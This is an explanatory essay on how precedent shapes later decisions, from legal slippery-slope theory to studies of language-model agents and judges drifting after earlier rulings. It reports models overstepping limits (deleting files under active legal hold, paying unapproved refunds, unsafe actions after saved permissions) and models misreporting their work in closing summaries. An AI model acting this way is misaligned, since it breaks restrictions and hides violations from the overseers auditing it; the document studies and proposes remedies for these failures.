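If one more customer joins the rising queue, 10 days late, and the clerk refuses them after granting a refund at 23 days, its rulings contradict each other. The refund commits the clerk to paying anyone less than 23 days late, and the refusal commits it to turning away anyone more than 10 days late. It would therefore have to both pay and refuse a new customer who is 12 days late.

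An auditor who searches the session for contradictions will accept the first five rulings and flag the sixth. But suppose the shop's manager used "slightly late" to mean up to 7 days. Then four of the first five rulings were mistakes, and the sixth, which the auditor flagged, correctly returned to the manager's standard.

How the original queues compare depends entirely on what the manager had in mind:

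| Limit the manager intended | Wrong rulings in the rising queue | Wrong rulings in the falling queue | Contradictions in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 days | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 21 days | 1 | 4 | 0 |

So the auditor cannot tell from counting contradictions how far the clerk's line has moved, or whether it moved in the right direction. The auditor needs a standard that the session cannot change. Comparing the clerk's rulings with rulings on the same requests in fresh contexts would show movement, though the fresh rulings might themselves be wrong. Comparing them with a limit that the manager wrote down beforehand would show errors as well as movement.

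### When precedents already conflict

The result and reason models both assume that the existing rulings are consistent. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo object in *When Precedents Clash* (2024) that real collections of cases may be inconsistent. A new ruling never removes an old conflict, so once a collection is inconsistent, testing whether the next ruling will keep it consistent is no longer useful.

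Their solution is to discard non-binding precedents before comparing the rest. They discard a ruling if it came from a court with no authority over the present one, if a court with the power to overrule it has since done so, or if the judges made it in ignorance of a binding precedent, which lawyers call per incuriam. Suppose Britain's Supreme Court rules for a plaintiff and later reverses itself, and the Court of Appeal then follows the old ruling without noticing the change. Neither the old ruling nor the Court of Appeal's binds anyone. If the remaining precedents conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails.

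In their model, rulings made on the same day or in the same week can count as simultaneous. Simultaneous rulings don't bind each other, because a court cannot follow reasons that nobody has published yet.

The dates of the clerk's own rulings are a poor guide to which ones to trust. If the limit is 7 days, preferring the latest ruling gives the right result, because it favours the refusal at 10 days over the refund at 23. Had the clerk made those rulings in the opposite order, preferring the latest would have favoured the mistaken refund. Lawyers do not always treat newer cases as better either. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz, 2024) lists the standard challenges to an argument from a past case, including that the case is too old to matter and that it is too recent to be well established.

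Ranking the authorities is more useful. If the shop treats the manager's written limit as the ruling of a higher court, any refund beyond that limit is a decision made in ignorance of binding authority, and the shop can disregard that refund decision in later rulings.

### How small steps add up

The formal models show that a line can move without contradiction, but they don't explain why a decision-maker would let it move. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the law professor Volokh, collects possible reasons. Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make one you oppose. Some of the mechanisms are political. For example, registering guns might make confiscation easier because the government would know which houses to search. Other mechanisms apply to rulings.

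The simplest way is for a court to give a vague reason, which later courts can apply to cases the first court never had in mind. A refund granted "in your circumstances" has the same weakness. An existing decision can also change what people think is reasonable. Volokh cites an experiment in which shoppers split evenly between a basic camera and a mid-range one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, shoppers preferred the mid-range camera to the basic one by more than two and a half to one. In the same way, once a court has accepted a modest step, a proposal that used to be the extreme option can look like a compromise.

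A demand for equal treatment can also push a court further than most of its members want to go. Volokh imagines nine judges deciding whether the state may punish insulting epithets, all of which the law currently protects. Four want to allow punishment of all epithets. The other five would rather protect all epithets than punish all of them, so a direct proposal to punish them all fails 5–4. But some of the five would most like to punish only bigoted epithets, and they join the four to pass that rule. The rest of the five think this rule is the worst option because it treats similar speech differently. Given the choice between it and punishing all epithets, they vote with the four to punish all epithets, a result that five of the nine judges like less than the original law.

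The mechanism that best matches the rising queue is tolerance of small changes. Judges lack the time to examine every precedent, so they tend to accept rulings close to earlier ones and question mainly the outliers. A rule can then move a long way in small steps, even though the same judges would have rejected the whole move at once. A manager who spot-checks the clerk might question a refund at 23 days if the previous one was at 3 days, but let it pass if the previous one was at 17.

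Some of this does not carry over to a single AI clerk. The voting example requires several judges with different preferences. People tolerate small changes partly because they are busy and don't want to quarrel with colleagues, but a model might follow nearby rulings for other reasons or not at all. Volokh also sets aside the case where people fear that a first step will change their own later decisions. This is the clerk's situation in a long session, although Volokh thinks parts of the analysis may apply there too.

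### Do slippery-slope arguments prove too much?

Critics reply that almost any decision could be the first step towards something terrible. Creating a police force could lead to a police state, and in some places it has, but few people conclude that towns should do without police. If that kind of risk were reason enough to refuse, the refund clerk would have to turn away the hospital patient in case someone later asked for a refund because of a work trip. The critics say that if the two cases differ in a way that matters, the clerk can grant the first and refuse the second.

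Volokh accepts that slippery-slope arguments cannot always be decisive, and claims only that one decision can make another more likely. How much that matters depends on how good the first decision is, how bad the second would be, and how much the first raises the chance of the second. A good distinction between the two helps only if later decision-makers actually draw it.

This answers the charge of proving too much, since a small risk of a minor harm is no reason to reject a good decision. Refusing the hospital patient would certainly be an error, and it would only prevent a possible one. In the invented figures used earlier, the exception raises the chance of wrongly refunding a later work trip by 25 percentage points, so it would take more than four customers with work trips for the expected number of extra mistakes to exceed one. Even then, the shop would do better to stop the clerk from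 wrongly extending the exception than to turn the patient away.

Firm limits can reduce the risk that small concessions lead to large ones. Volokh argues that strong constitutional rights can make people more willing to accept small restrictions, because they know the courts will block larger ones. Similarly, if a manager sets an absolute limit of 14 days, the clerk can be generous at 5 or 8 days without worrying about where it will lead.

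Volokh's reply is weakest in its evidence about how likely the slide is. The top rate of American income tax was 2% in the 1890s and 91% in the 1950s, but the later rates might have come even without the earlier tax. Volokh admits that it is usually very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. Unlike a country, a shop can test whether its first refund led to later ones, by rerunning its queue with that refund removed.

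## Can one correct exception lead to a wrong one?

Tian and colleagues tested small language models this way, changing one early case in a queue and checking how the model ruled on a later one. They found that a correct exception can lead to a wrong one. In one run, a model called Nemotron-3.5 was deleting old files from a shared drive. One file had been under a legal hold, an order to keep it as possible evidence, but the legal department had lifted the hold, so the model was right to delete it. Four items later, it deleted a file whose hold was still in force. When the researchers replaced the file whose hold had been lifted with an ordinary one, the model stopped at the held file and asked the user what to do.

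Precedent did not settle any of the requests in the growing queue of late returns, but here the rule settles both cases. A lawyer would easily distinguish the two files, because the hold had been lifted only on the first.

### Two queues that differ in one item

The small models decide whether to carry out, skip or ask the user about each request from a larger cloud model. Tian and colleagues describe carrying out a request as "releasing" the item, and count any release of a restricted item as a violation.

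Every queue has ten items, and item 7 is always restricted. Item 3 is either an ordinary item with no restriction or a look-alike. A look-alike has the same kind of marking as item 7, but someone with authority has lifted its restriction.

| Task | Item 7, still restricted | Look-alike at item 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting old files | Under an active legal hold | The legal department released the hold |
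| Approving refunds | Above the agent's limit, no manager's approval | A named manager approved it |
| Removing unused software packages | Other code still imports it | A clean rescan and an approval |

The model has to infer the restriction from the item's record, for example from a legal-hold tag that nobody has released, because the instructions do not state it as a rule.

The precedent effect, Δ, is the difference between the violation rates in the two versions of the queue:

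Δ = P(release of item 7 | look-alike at item 3) − P(release of item 7 | ordinary item at item 3)

Nemotron-3.5 released item 7 in 813 of 1,536 runs after the look-alike and in 84 of 1,536 after the ordinary item, so its Δ is about 47 percentage points. A model would have a Δ of zero if it judged each item on its own record, but also if it released every restricted item.

The comparison isolates the early case because the two versions share the instructions, the restricted item and the eight other items. Changing item 3 instead of removing it also keeps the versions equally long, so length cannot explain the gap. The model should release item 3 in both versions, so the gap is also unlikely to come from merely having deleted or approved something before. Chance affects both versions alike and tends to average out over many runs. The model's answers to items 4, 5 and 6 may differ between versions,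 but any systematic difference also results from the change to item 3.

Δ measures the effect of meeting a look-alike, whether or not the model releases it. Qwen3.5-4B released it in only about two thirds of runs, and Tian and colleagues counted all the runs. Keeping only those with a release would have selected runs in which the model was already more permissive. Counting every run avoids that problem but probably makes the effect of an actual release look smaller.

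Two language models checked the labels. Both classified the release of item 7 as a violation after every version of the history, so the precedent does not change the right answer. No humans checked the labels, and one of the two reviewers, Qwen3.8-27B, was also a model under test.

### How far the models moved

Tian and colleagues tested 13 models with downloadable weights from nine developers, all small enough to run on one graphics processor. The table gives each model's safe rate, the share of runs without a violation. It also gives the number of parameters in use, because some models use only part of their network for each token.

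| Model | Parameters in billions (in use per token) | Safe rate after ordinary item | Safe rate after look-alike | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5 | 30 (3) | 94.5% | 47.1% | 47.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.7 (all) | 99.0% | 69.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.7 (all) | 99.5% | 76.6% | 22.9 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 31.6 (3) | 74.5% | 52.1% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 36 (3) | 99.5% | 85.9% | 13.5 |
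| GLM-4.7-Flash | 31.2 (3) | 77.6% | 67.2% | 10.4 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 (all) | 92.2% | 82.8% | 9.4 |
| granite-4.2-8B | 8.8 (all) | 94.8% | 85.9% | 8.9 |
| Jais-3-7B | 9.0 (all) | 99.6% | 90.9% | 8.7 |
| EXAONE-4.5-33B | 34.4 (all) | 99.9% | 94.7% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8.0 (all) | 100% | 96.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27.8 (all) | 100% | 98.9% | 1.1 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36.2 (all) | 100% | 99.7% | 0.3 |

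Every model moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts. Qwen3.5-9B is the most worrying for anyone who tests a model before using it. It made one violation in 192 runs after the ordinary item and 45 in 192 after the look-alike, so a tester who used only ordinary queues would have passed it. Nemotron-Cascade-2 would be unreliable even without the drift, because it released the restricted item in a quarter of runs without the precedent.

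Seed-OSS-36B, at the bottom of the table, made four violations in 1,536 runs after the look-alike and none after the ordinary item. That gap could easily be chance, although a repeat with new items again gave a tiny rise. Qwen3.8-27B made 17 violations after the look-alike and none after the ordinary item, a difference that is unlikely to be chance but matters much less in practice.

The table overstates the typical effect because it shows each model at the sampling setting where the effect was largest. Tian and colleagues also ran the models at one common setting, with 192 runs per version. Eight showed a clear rise in violations at that setting. Qwen3.8-27B and Seed-OSS-36B made no violations, and the rises for Jais-3-7B and Gemma-4-E4B were too small to distinguish reliably from zero. EXAONE-4.5-33B ran only the ordinary version at that setting.

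The number of parameters a model uses per token might explain the differences, but its total size does not. Among the seven largest models, the four that use only 3 billion parameters per token lost between 10 and 48 points, while the three that use all their parameters lost at most about 5. All seven ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so compression alone cannot explain the gap. However, the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment was not designed to test this.

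The effect is not sampling noise. It recurred in all 17 repeat runs on seven of the affected models, and it persisted when the models always chose the most likely token. In that setting, the look-alike turned many correct refusals or questions into releases and never did the reverse. The effect also persisted in queues of 20 and 30 items.

The effect depends on the task, however. Tian and colleagues tested seven affected models on three new tasks, with two sets of items for each. Four models showed a clear effect when approving timesheets, which closely resembles approving refunds. Two or three did when dispatching maintenance work, and none did when sending out contracts for signature.

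### What carries over from the first ruling

The look-alike could mislead a model in two ways. Seeing a hold lifted might make holds in general seem unimportant to the model, or the model might repeat what it did last time. To separate these possibilities, Tian and colleagues edited the history of runs in which the model had released the look-alike. They changed the release to a skip or a question to the user, kept everything else, including the notice that lifted the hold, and had the model rule on item 7 again.

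In all seven models in the main version of this test, an edited skip at item 3 made a skip at item 7 more likely, and a question made another question more likely. So the model's own ruling affects its later ones, as do the facts of the earlier case. The edited skip was a mistake, since the model should have released the look-alike, but in this experiment it led to better rulings at item 7 than the correct ruling did.

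Models generally tend to imitate their previous answers, as Wan, Cao and colleagues describe in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), but that explains only part of this result. When Tian and colleagues made the same swap at an ordinary item, it changed the later skip rate only about a fifth as much. The earlier ruling has the most influence when the two cases look alike.

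The same thing happened with refund amounts. The restricted refund was for $2,400 and had no manager's approval. Without a precedent, Qwen3.5-4B never paid it. After paying an approved refund of $210, it paid the restricted one in 14% of runs, and after an approved refund of $2,150, it did so in 56%. The approval justified the first payment, so a closer amount makes the cases more similar without making the unapproved refund any more acceptable.

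One precedent was enough, and extra ones added little. In a queue of two items, Nemotron-3.5 released the restricted item in 54% of runs after one look-alike, compared with 6% after an ordinary item. Four look-alikes raised this to 63%. The effect also did not fade over a short queue. With a single look-alike eight items back, the rate was 59%. This jump after one case differs from the small steps of the rising queue.

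Tian and colleagues also deleted the look-alike's part of the history from runs that had ended in a violation. In the two smaller Qwen models, this cut the probability of the violation by over 90%, after allowing for the effect of deleting an ordinary item. In Nemotron-Cascade-2, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it cut the probability by about a quarter to a half, so those violations also had other causes.

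### The model registers the restriction and still calls the item allowed

Tian and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B release item 7 because they have stopped registering that it is marked. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe distinguished the restricted item from an ordinary one perfectly, with or without the precedent. But it also classified the look-alike as restricted, even though somebody had lifted its restriction. The probe therefore detects the marking, but does not show that the model has worked out whether the restriction still applies.

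The researchers then had some models write a one-word verdict before each action. In four of them, including both Qwen models, most of the extra violations followed the verdict ALLOWED. So these models seem to misjudge the case rather than knowingly break a rule, although the earlier ruling can also influence the verdict itself.

Other models can judge an action forbidden and still prefer it to the alternatives. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters sometimes did this. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to push the verdict towards "block", the preference for the action barely changed, so correcting the verdict would do little to change what such a model prefers. In the queue experiment, the verdict and the action are usually wrong together, so information about the item's status has a better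 chance of correcting both.

Tian and colleagues tried this by writing each item's status beside it wherever it appeared. The labels removed at least 87% of the precedent effect in every model they tested this way, and wherever they compared the two methods, labelling removed more of the effect than restating the rule did. This suggests that the models' main difficulty is applying the rule to the particular item. Labelling is less useful as a remedy, because the label gives the model the answer, and a system that already has reliable labels could block the release directly.

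A correct label does not guarantee a correct action either. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked models to archive files without touching locked ones, while a background process kept changing the locks. When Qwen3.5-9B did no reasoning before the command, 40% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. An accurate table of every lock, placed just before the command, reduced this to 16%, and the model's own written reasoning reduced it to 4%. The two results are compatible because the 87% refers only to the extra violations after a precedent. A label can cancel the influence of an earlier case without preventing the errors the model would have made anyway.

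Some models also gave a false account of what they had done. After paying the $2,400 refund, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its closing summary that two large refunds "had manager approval", when only the first did. Granite-4.2-8B deleted a file under legal hold and reported no conflicts with legal holds. An auditor who read only these summaries would not notice the violations. Even an auditor who looked for the first wrong step would pass over the earlier ruling that led to it, because that ruling was correct.

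### Training a model to treat the two cases differently

Tian and colleagues propose a remedy called Paired Decision Distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained students on whole sequences that the teacher had generated. Tian and colleagues adapt this method to rulings in a queue.

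The researchers first generate 384 queues, each with a restricted item and a look-alike that the model should release. The look-alike comes first in some queues and second in others. Each queue also has a mirror, in which the restricted item's record reappears with its restriction lifted. The same record should therefore be withheld in one conversation and released in the other, so a student cannot succeed by refusing everything with a legal-hold tag.

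The teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, then works through every queue and mirror once. Tian and colleagues chose it because the precedent had almost no effect on it. The student learns whatever the teacher did, right or wrong, so the researchers would have stopped if the teacher had released more than 19 of the 384 restricted items. They discard conversations with badly formed replies but do not discard any for being wrong.

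From each remaining conversation they keep four of the teacher's replies: its rulings on the look-alike, the restricted item and one ordinary item, and one reply that moves on to the next item. This gives 2,808 training examples. Each example pairs the conversation so far, h, and the current item, x, with the teacher's reply, a. Training raises the probability that the student gives that reply by minimising the sum of −log P(a | h, x) over the examples.

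Training leaves the student's original weights unchanged and adjusts only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the technique in *LoRA* and found that it could cut the number of trainable parameters in one large model by a factor of 10,000 without slowing the model down in use. Tian and colleagues accept a student only if it still completes ordinary items and does not ask the user about them noticeably more often than before.

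They trained eleven of the affected models this way. On new items from the same three tasks, all eleven had safe rates of at least 99.9% after a precedent, including Nemotron-3.5, which had started at 47.1%. Each model also released the look-alike at least as often as before, so the improvement did not come from refusing more. The models' general knowledge held up on a standard test, but GLM-4.7-Flash may have become somewhat worse at following instructions.

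Both the pairing and the choice of teacher affect how safe the students are. When the researchers left the released look-alike out of the training queues, the two smaller Qwen students still reached safe rates of 94% and 98%, but granite-4.2-8B fell to 42%, from 82% with no training. Students that learned from Nemotron-3.5's actions had safe rates below 40%.

It is less clear whether the students learned a general lesson or a habit specific to the three training tasks. On timesheets and maintenance orders, which contributed no training examples, the adapter removed nearly all of the effect in most of the models that clearly showed one. In Nemotron-Cascade-2, it removed all of the effect on the original tasks but only about 9% on these two, which is indistinguishable from zero.

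### Retraining or a second look in a fresh context

A simpler remedy is to have the same model judge each proposed release again in a fresh context, and to allow it only if the model still considers it permitted. This check removed all of the effect in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, about 64% of it in Nemotron-Cascade-2 and GLM-4.7-Flash, and none of it in granite-4.2-8B. Overall, the check also made the models ask the user about ordinary items more often.

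Of the two remedies, the fresh-context check needs no training but adds a model call, with a prompt of roughly 650 to 800 characters, to every release. The adapter has to be trained, but once in place it adds no text or calls. Training one on a single high-end consumer graphics card takes under an hour for the smaller models and about a day for the slowest. All the training in the paper, including the experiments that left parts out, took about 63 hours of computing.

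A shop with a few dozen late returns a week would probably do better with the second look. To train its own adapter, it would need access to the model's weights, and it would have to write realistic pairs of exceptions and find a teacher that handles them well. The adapter makes more sense on a phone or laptop that handles many requests with little computing power to spare. Either way, the shop still has to check whether the rulings are correct, because a second look repeats any mistake the model makes without a precedent, and a student learns its teacher's standard even if it is too strict or too lenient.

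### How far the result reaches

The main experiments used generated queues and models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be in many deployed systems. In the file-locking task, Mouseli and Moayedi found that reasoning before each command cut the share of forbidden attempts from 23% to about 2% in Qwen3-8B and from 15% to 3–5% in Qwen3.5-9B.

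Tian and colleagues made a partial check with reasoning switched on, using the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench* in which both the agent and a simulated customer can use tools. They added a rule that the agent may not lift a phone line's suspension after the contract has ended. They compared runs in which the agent had just correctly lifted a different suspension with runs in which it had just turned on roaming for another line.

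All four models tested broke the rule more often after a suspension was correctly lifted. Nemotron-3.5 went from 18 violations in 384 runs to 237, so reasoning did not prevent the effect. Qwen3.5-9B went from 2 in 768 to 19, a much smaller rise than in the generated queues. But turning on roaming is a different kind of action from lifting a suspension, so some of the gap may come from models repeating their last action. The check covered only 24 customers and only models that had already shown the effect.

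Evidence on larger models is indirect. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals recorded on past cases made new approvals more likely in four of seven models, but not in the largest Claude and GPT models tested. This might suggest that the problem fades as models improve.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. In its experiments, users told frontier models to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the models saved notes about this for later sessions. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of simulated high-stakes tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without them, both did so less than 1% of the time. These models applied a harmless permission much too broadly, but it came from a user and reached the later task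 through saved memory, whereas the small models extended their own correct rulings within a single queue.

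## Do verdicts given in one session influence each other?

Tian and colleagues chose earlier cases to resemble a later one. Most work reaches a model in a less contrived order. A school may ask it to grade a stack of answers, or a forum may ask it to check a day's comments. Both often put dozens of unrelated items in one prompt to save money.

Providers charge for every token a model reads, and each request must repeat the instructions. If the instructions take 5,000 tokens and each item takes 200, judging 25 items separately uses 130,000 input tokens, compared with 10,000 for a single prompt. Xie and Alanwar cite a study by Pipal and colleagues (2026) in which batches of 25 to 100 texts cut token costs by more than 80%, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Developers also batch questions about a single item. A judge can check an answer against each criterion in a separate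 call, which *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls independent evaluation, or against all the criteria at once, which it calls batched evaluation.

Batching relies on the seldom-stated assumption that the verdict on an item depends only on that item. Xie and Alanwar call this separability. A separable judge gives an item the same verdict regardless of which other items share the prompt, what order they are in, or where the item appears in the list.

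### How often a new batch changes the decision

In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, a student had to explain how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The student correctly wrote, in clumsy English, that the optimum lies within the range. A human marked the answer correct, and so did the model Qwen3-4B when it graded the answer alone. When the model graded the same answer in three random batches of 25, it marked it partially correct in two and correct in the third.

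To find out how common this is, Xie and Alanwar took 2,000 items for each of three tasks: rating the harm in social-media comments, grading short science answers, and guessing a reviewer's star rating from the review. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone, and then three more times in random batches of 25. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling cannot explain any differences between verdicts.

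On harm and grading, randomly regrouping the items into new batches changed 11–22% of decisions, such as whether a student's answer counts as correct. Rewording the instruction or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%, and numerical rounding changed about 0.5–2%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6–15% of their decisions. Small batches helped only a little. Even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those the model made when judging each item alone.

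Batching hardly changed accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured as the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen harmful comment above a harmless one, or a correct answer above an incorrect one. The change was between −0.033 and +0.010. Accuracy can stay the same even when verdicts change, because batching can correct one mistake and introduce another. Suppose a grader marks each answer twice, in different batches, and gets 25% wrong each time but only 18% wrong both times. Its accuracy is 75% each time, but 14% of students get a different result depending on the batch.

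Some models also became more lenient overall when they judged comments in batches. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it judged them alone and 31% in batches, and Granite's rate fell from 59% to 43%. Both ranked the comments slightly better in batches, so a forum that checked only the ranking would have approved the switch to batches, even though it left many more comments up.

### Why a small push flips many decisions

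Suppose a model would remove a comment in 90% of all possible batches. If a forum puts the comment in two random batches, the chance that the model removes it in one and keeps it in the other is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. In general, the chance is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of batches in which the model removes the comment. It is highest, at 50%, when p is one half, and zero when the model makes the same decision in every batch.

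The average of this chance over all items is the expected flip rate between two random divisions. This rate understates how many items can flip, because an item may get the same decision in two batches and a different one in a third. Over six batches, between a quarter and a half of the harm and grading items got both decisions at least once.

A model's decision depends on whether its score for an item passes a cut-off, so a small shift in scores changes decisions only for items near the cut-off. Larger shifts change more decisions. Let D be the share of the variance in scores that comes from the batch instead of the item. The size of a typical shift grows with √D, because variance is an average of squared differences. When half the items lie above the cut-off and D is small, about √(2D)/π of decisions flip. A batch effect that accounts for 1% of the variance therefore flips about 4.5% of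 decisions, and one that accounts for 10% flips about 14%.

The loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to D, which is much smaller than √D when D is small. This is another reason accuracy tests tend to miss the problem.

The effect nearly disappears on easy items. Dividing the items into new batches changed only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about whether a review had at least four stars. The models gave a different number of stars in 16–21% of cases, but most of these changes did not cross the four-star threshold. On harder tasks, even confident verdicts are less stable. Among harm and grading items that a model was sure about when it judged them alone, 6–21% flipped between batches.

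### Earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts both matter

When a model judges items in a batch, it reads both the other items and its own earlier verdicts. Only the verdicts are precedents. To separate their effect from that of the other items, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict, edited part of the preceding text, and recorded what it would write next.

Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, while keeping the items' texts, changed 7–23% of decisions. Replacing the texts while keeping the verdicts changed 9–26%. So both a model's own earlier rulings and the facts of neighbouring cases influence its next ruling.

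Swapping the earlier texts and their verdicts together changed 9–22% of decisions, less than the sum of the separate effects. This is probably because swapping only one leaves verdicts that don't fit their texts, and that mismatch can itself change decisions. When the earlier verdicts were replaced with those the model had given the same texts when it judged them alone, which do fit, only 2–12% of decisions changed. Lowering every earlier verdict by one level changed 8–54% of decisions, depending on the model and task. These figures count changes in both directions, so they don't show whether a run of harsh verdicts makes the next one harsher.

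The order of items within a batch affected decisions more than which items were in it. Shuffling the same 25 items changed 10–21% of decisions, nearly as many as dividing all the items into new batches did. A student's grade could therefore depend on where the answer came in the pile.

An operator might try to cancel this by judging each batch in several orders and taking a majority vote. Using nine orders required nine times as much judging and still left 52–60% of the flips between divisions. This is partly because voting can average out the effect of an item's position, but not the effect of the other items in its batch, which are the same in every vote.

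Voting over fifteen random batches also varies an item's neighbours, but the majority still disagreed with the model's verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases, compared with 10.9–19.8% for a single batch. Batching therefore shifts many verdicts systematically, and repetition doesn't remove the shift. The verdict on the item alone is not always better, since in four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label in more than half of the cases where the two disagreed.

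### A yes makes the next yes less likely

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, measured whether a verdict makes the same verdict more or less likely on the next item. They asked three commercial models to accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one context each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came directly after a rejection and 66.6% of those directly after an acceptance. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.9 to 8.9 percentage points.

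Part of this gap would appear even if Gemini's earlier rulings had no effect on its later ones. Every session contains the same 30 proposals, so after a good one appears, one fewer remains. But this could produce a gap of at most 1 in 29, or about 3.4 percentage points, so it cannot explain the whole result.

Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that estimates the quality of each proposal separately, which deals with this problem. Its simplest form is:

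P(accept) = σ(θ + βY + u)

Here θ is the proposal's quality by this judge's standard. Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if the judge rejected it. u is how lenient the judge is throughout that session. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the sum into a probability. The full version adds a term for the first proposal, which has no predecessor, and can include rulings further back.

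β was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made them less likely to accept the next. For Claude Haiku 4.5, β was about −1.06, which means that a proposal with a 50% chance of being accepted after three rejections would have a 26% chance if the judge had accepted the one just before it. Gemini's rulings were influenced only by the previous ruling, while Claude's and GPT-5.4-mini's were influenced by the previous three. When Li and Ding collected 100 new sessions, 34 of the 36 rates they checked, such as how often an acceptance followed a rejection, fell within the range the formula predicted.

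Whole sessions also differed in leniency. For GPT-5.4-mini, a proposal with a 50% chance of approval in a typical session would have about a 75% chance in a session one standard deviation more lenient. The formula doesn't explain the cause of these differences. They could arise if the judge became strict or lenient early in a session and stayed that way, even while its verdicts alternated from one case to the next.

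People also tend to alternate their decisions. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were less likely to decide a case one way if they had decided the previous one that way. The merits of the cases did not explain the pattern. They attributed it mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely to come next.

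The models may alternate for a different reason. Accepted proposals are better on average than rejected ones, so a proposal that follows an accepted one may compare badly with it. Li and Ding's formula cannot distinguish a reaction to the previous ruling from a reaction to the previous proposal. They show that averaging over many random orders still finds the best proposal if it is clearly better than the rest, but this doesn't help an applicant whose proposal the judge reads only once.

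### A study whose numbers and text disagree

Temkit's *AMEL* (2026) tested how a lopsided run of verdicts affects later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. They answered in a fresh context and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. Temkit constructed these histories so that the answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes", or evenly split.

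Across all comparisons, the history changed a model's most common answer 15.3% of the time. The rate was about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because each comparison used ten randomly sampled answers per condition.

After a history of mostly "no" answers, Temkit's bias score is the share of "no" answers minus the share in a fresh context, so a positive score means that the models followed the history. The average score was −0.113. By this definition, the models answered "no" about 11 percentage points less often after that history, but Temkit writes that it moved them towards "no".

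The token probabilities also shifted towards "yes". In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 13% on the code questions, and every history raised it, including the mostly negative ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probability started at 14% and also rose with every history. In five examples about forum comments, GPT-4.1 Nano answered "no" all ten times in a fresh context and "yes" all ten times after a mostly negative history.

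The written description is therefore probably wrong about the direction. Temkit has released the models' answers, so a recount could determine the direction. The flip rate is the same in either case because it includes changes in both directions.

If the formula is right, "yes" answers rose after all three kinds of history, by about 11 points after mostly "no" verdicts, 10 after a balanced history and 5 after mostly "yes". Most of the effect would then come from having judged other items at all, rather than from what the verdicts were. A further test fits this reading, since fifty trivia questions, such as the capital of France, shifted two models' answers much less than fifty balanced judgments did.

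The effect was the same size after 5 turns as after 50, though it didn't level off completely in every model. Llama's probability of "yes" rose by another 4 points between 5 and 50 turns of mostly "no", and by 13 points with mostly "yes". Temkit did not test fewer than 5 turns, so the shift might appear after a single turn.

Temkit also reports that the position of the biased turns in the conversation makes no difference. Five "no" answers had the same effect at the start of 50 turns, at the end, or spread throughout. But the other 45 turns were balanced judgments, and 50 balanced judgments alone had moved the same two models about as far. The five "no" answers may therefore have added nothing, in which case the test could not have detected an effect of position.

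### Showing a judge an earlier score

An earlier ruling can also concern the same item the judge is about to assess, as when a student resubmits an essay or a customer appeals a refusal. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, using eight models and 20 fixed texts. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt gave no history in one condition and described the text as a revision in another. In a third, it also gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers drew at random from scores below the pass mark.

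Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full set of details than with no history. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's scores barely changed, and Llama-3.1-8B's showed no clear change.

On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1 gave a lower score after seeing any earlier score, and it hardly mattered whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model may have treated the text as one that had failed before, so anchoring, the pull towards a number someone has just seen, may not be the best description of the effect. On a summarization text, however, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would raise the next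 verdict.

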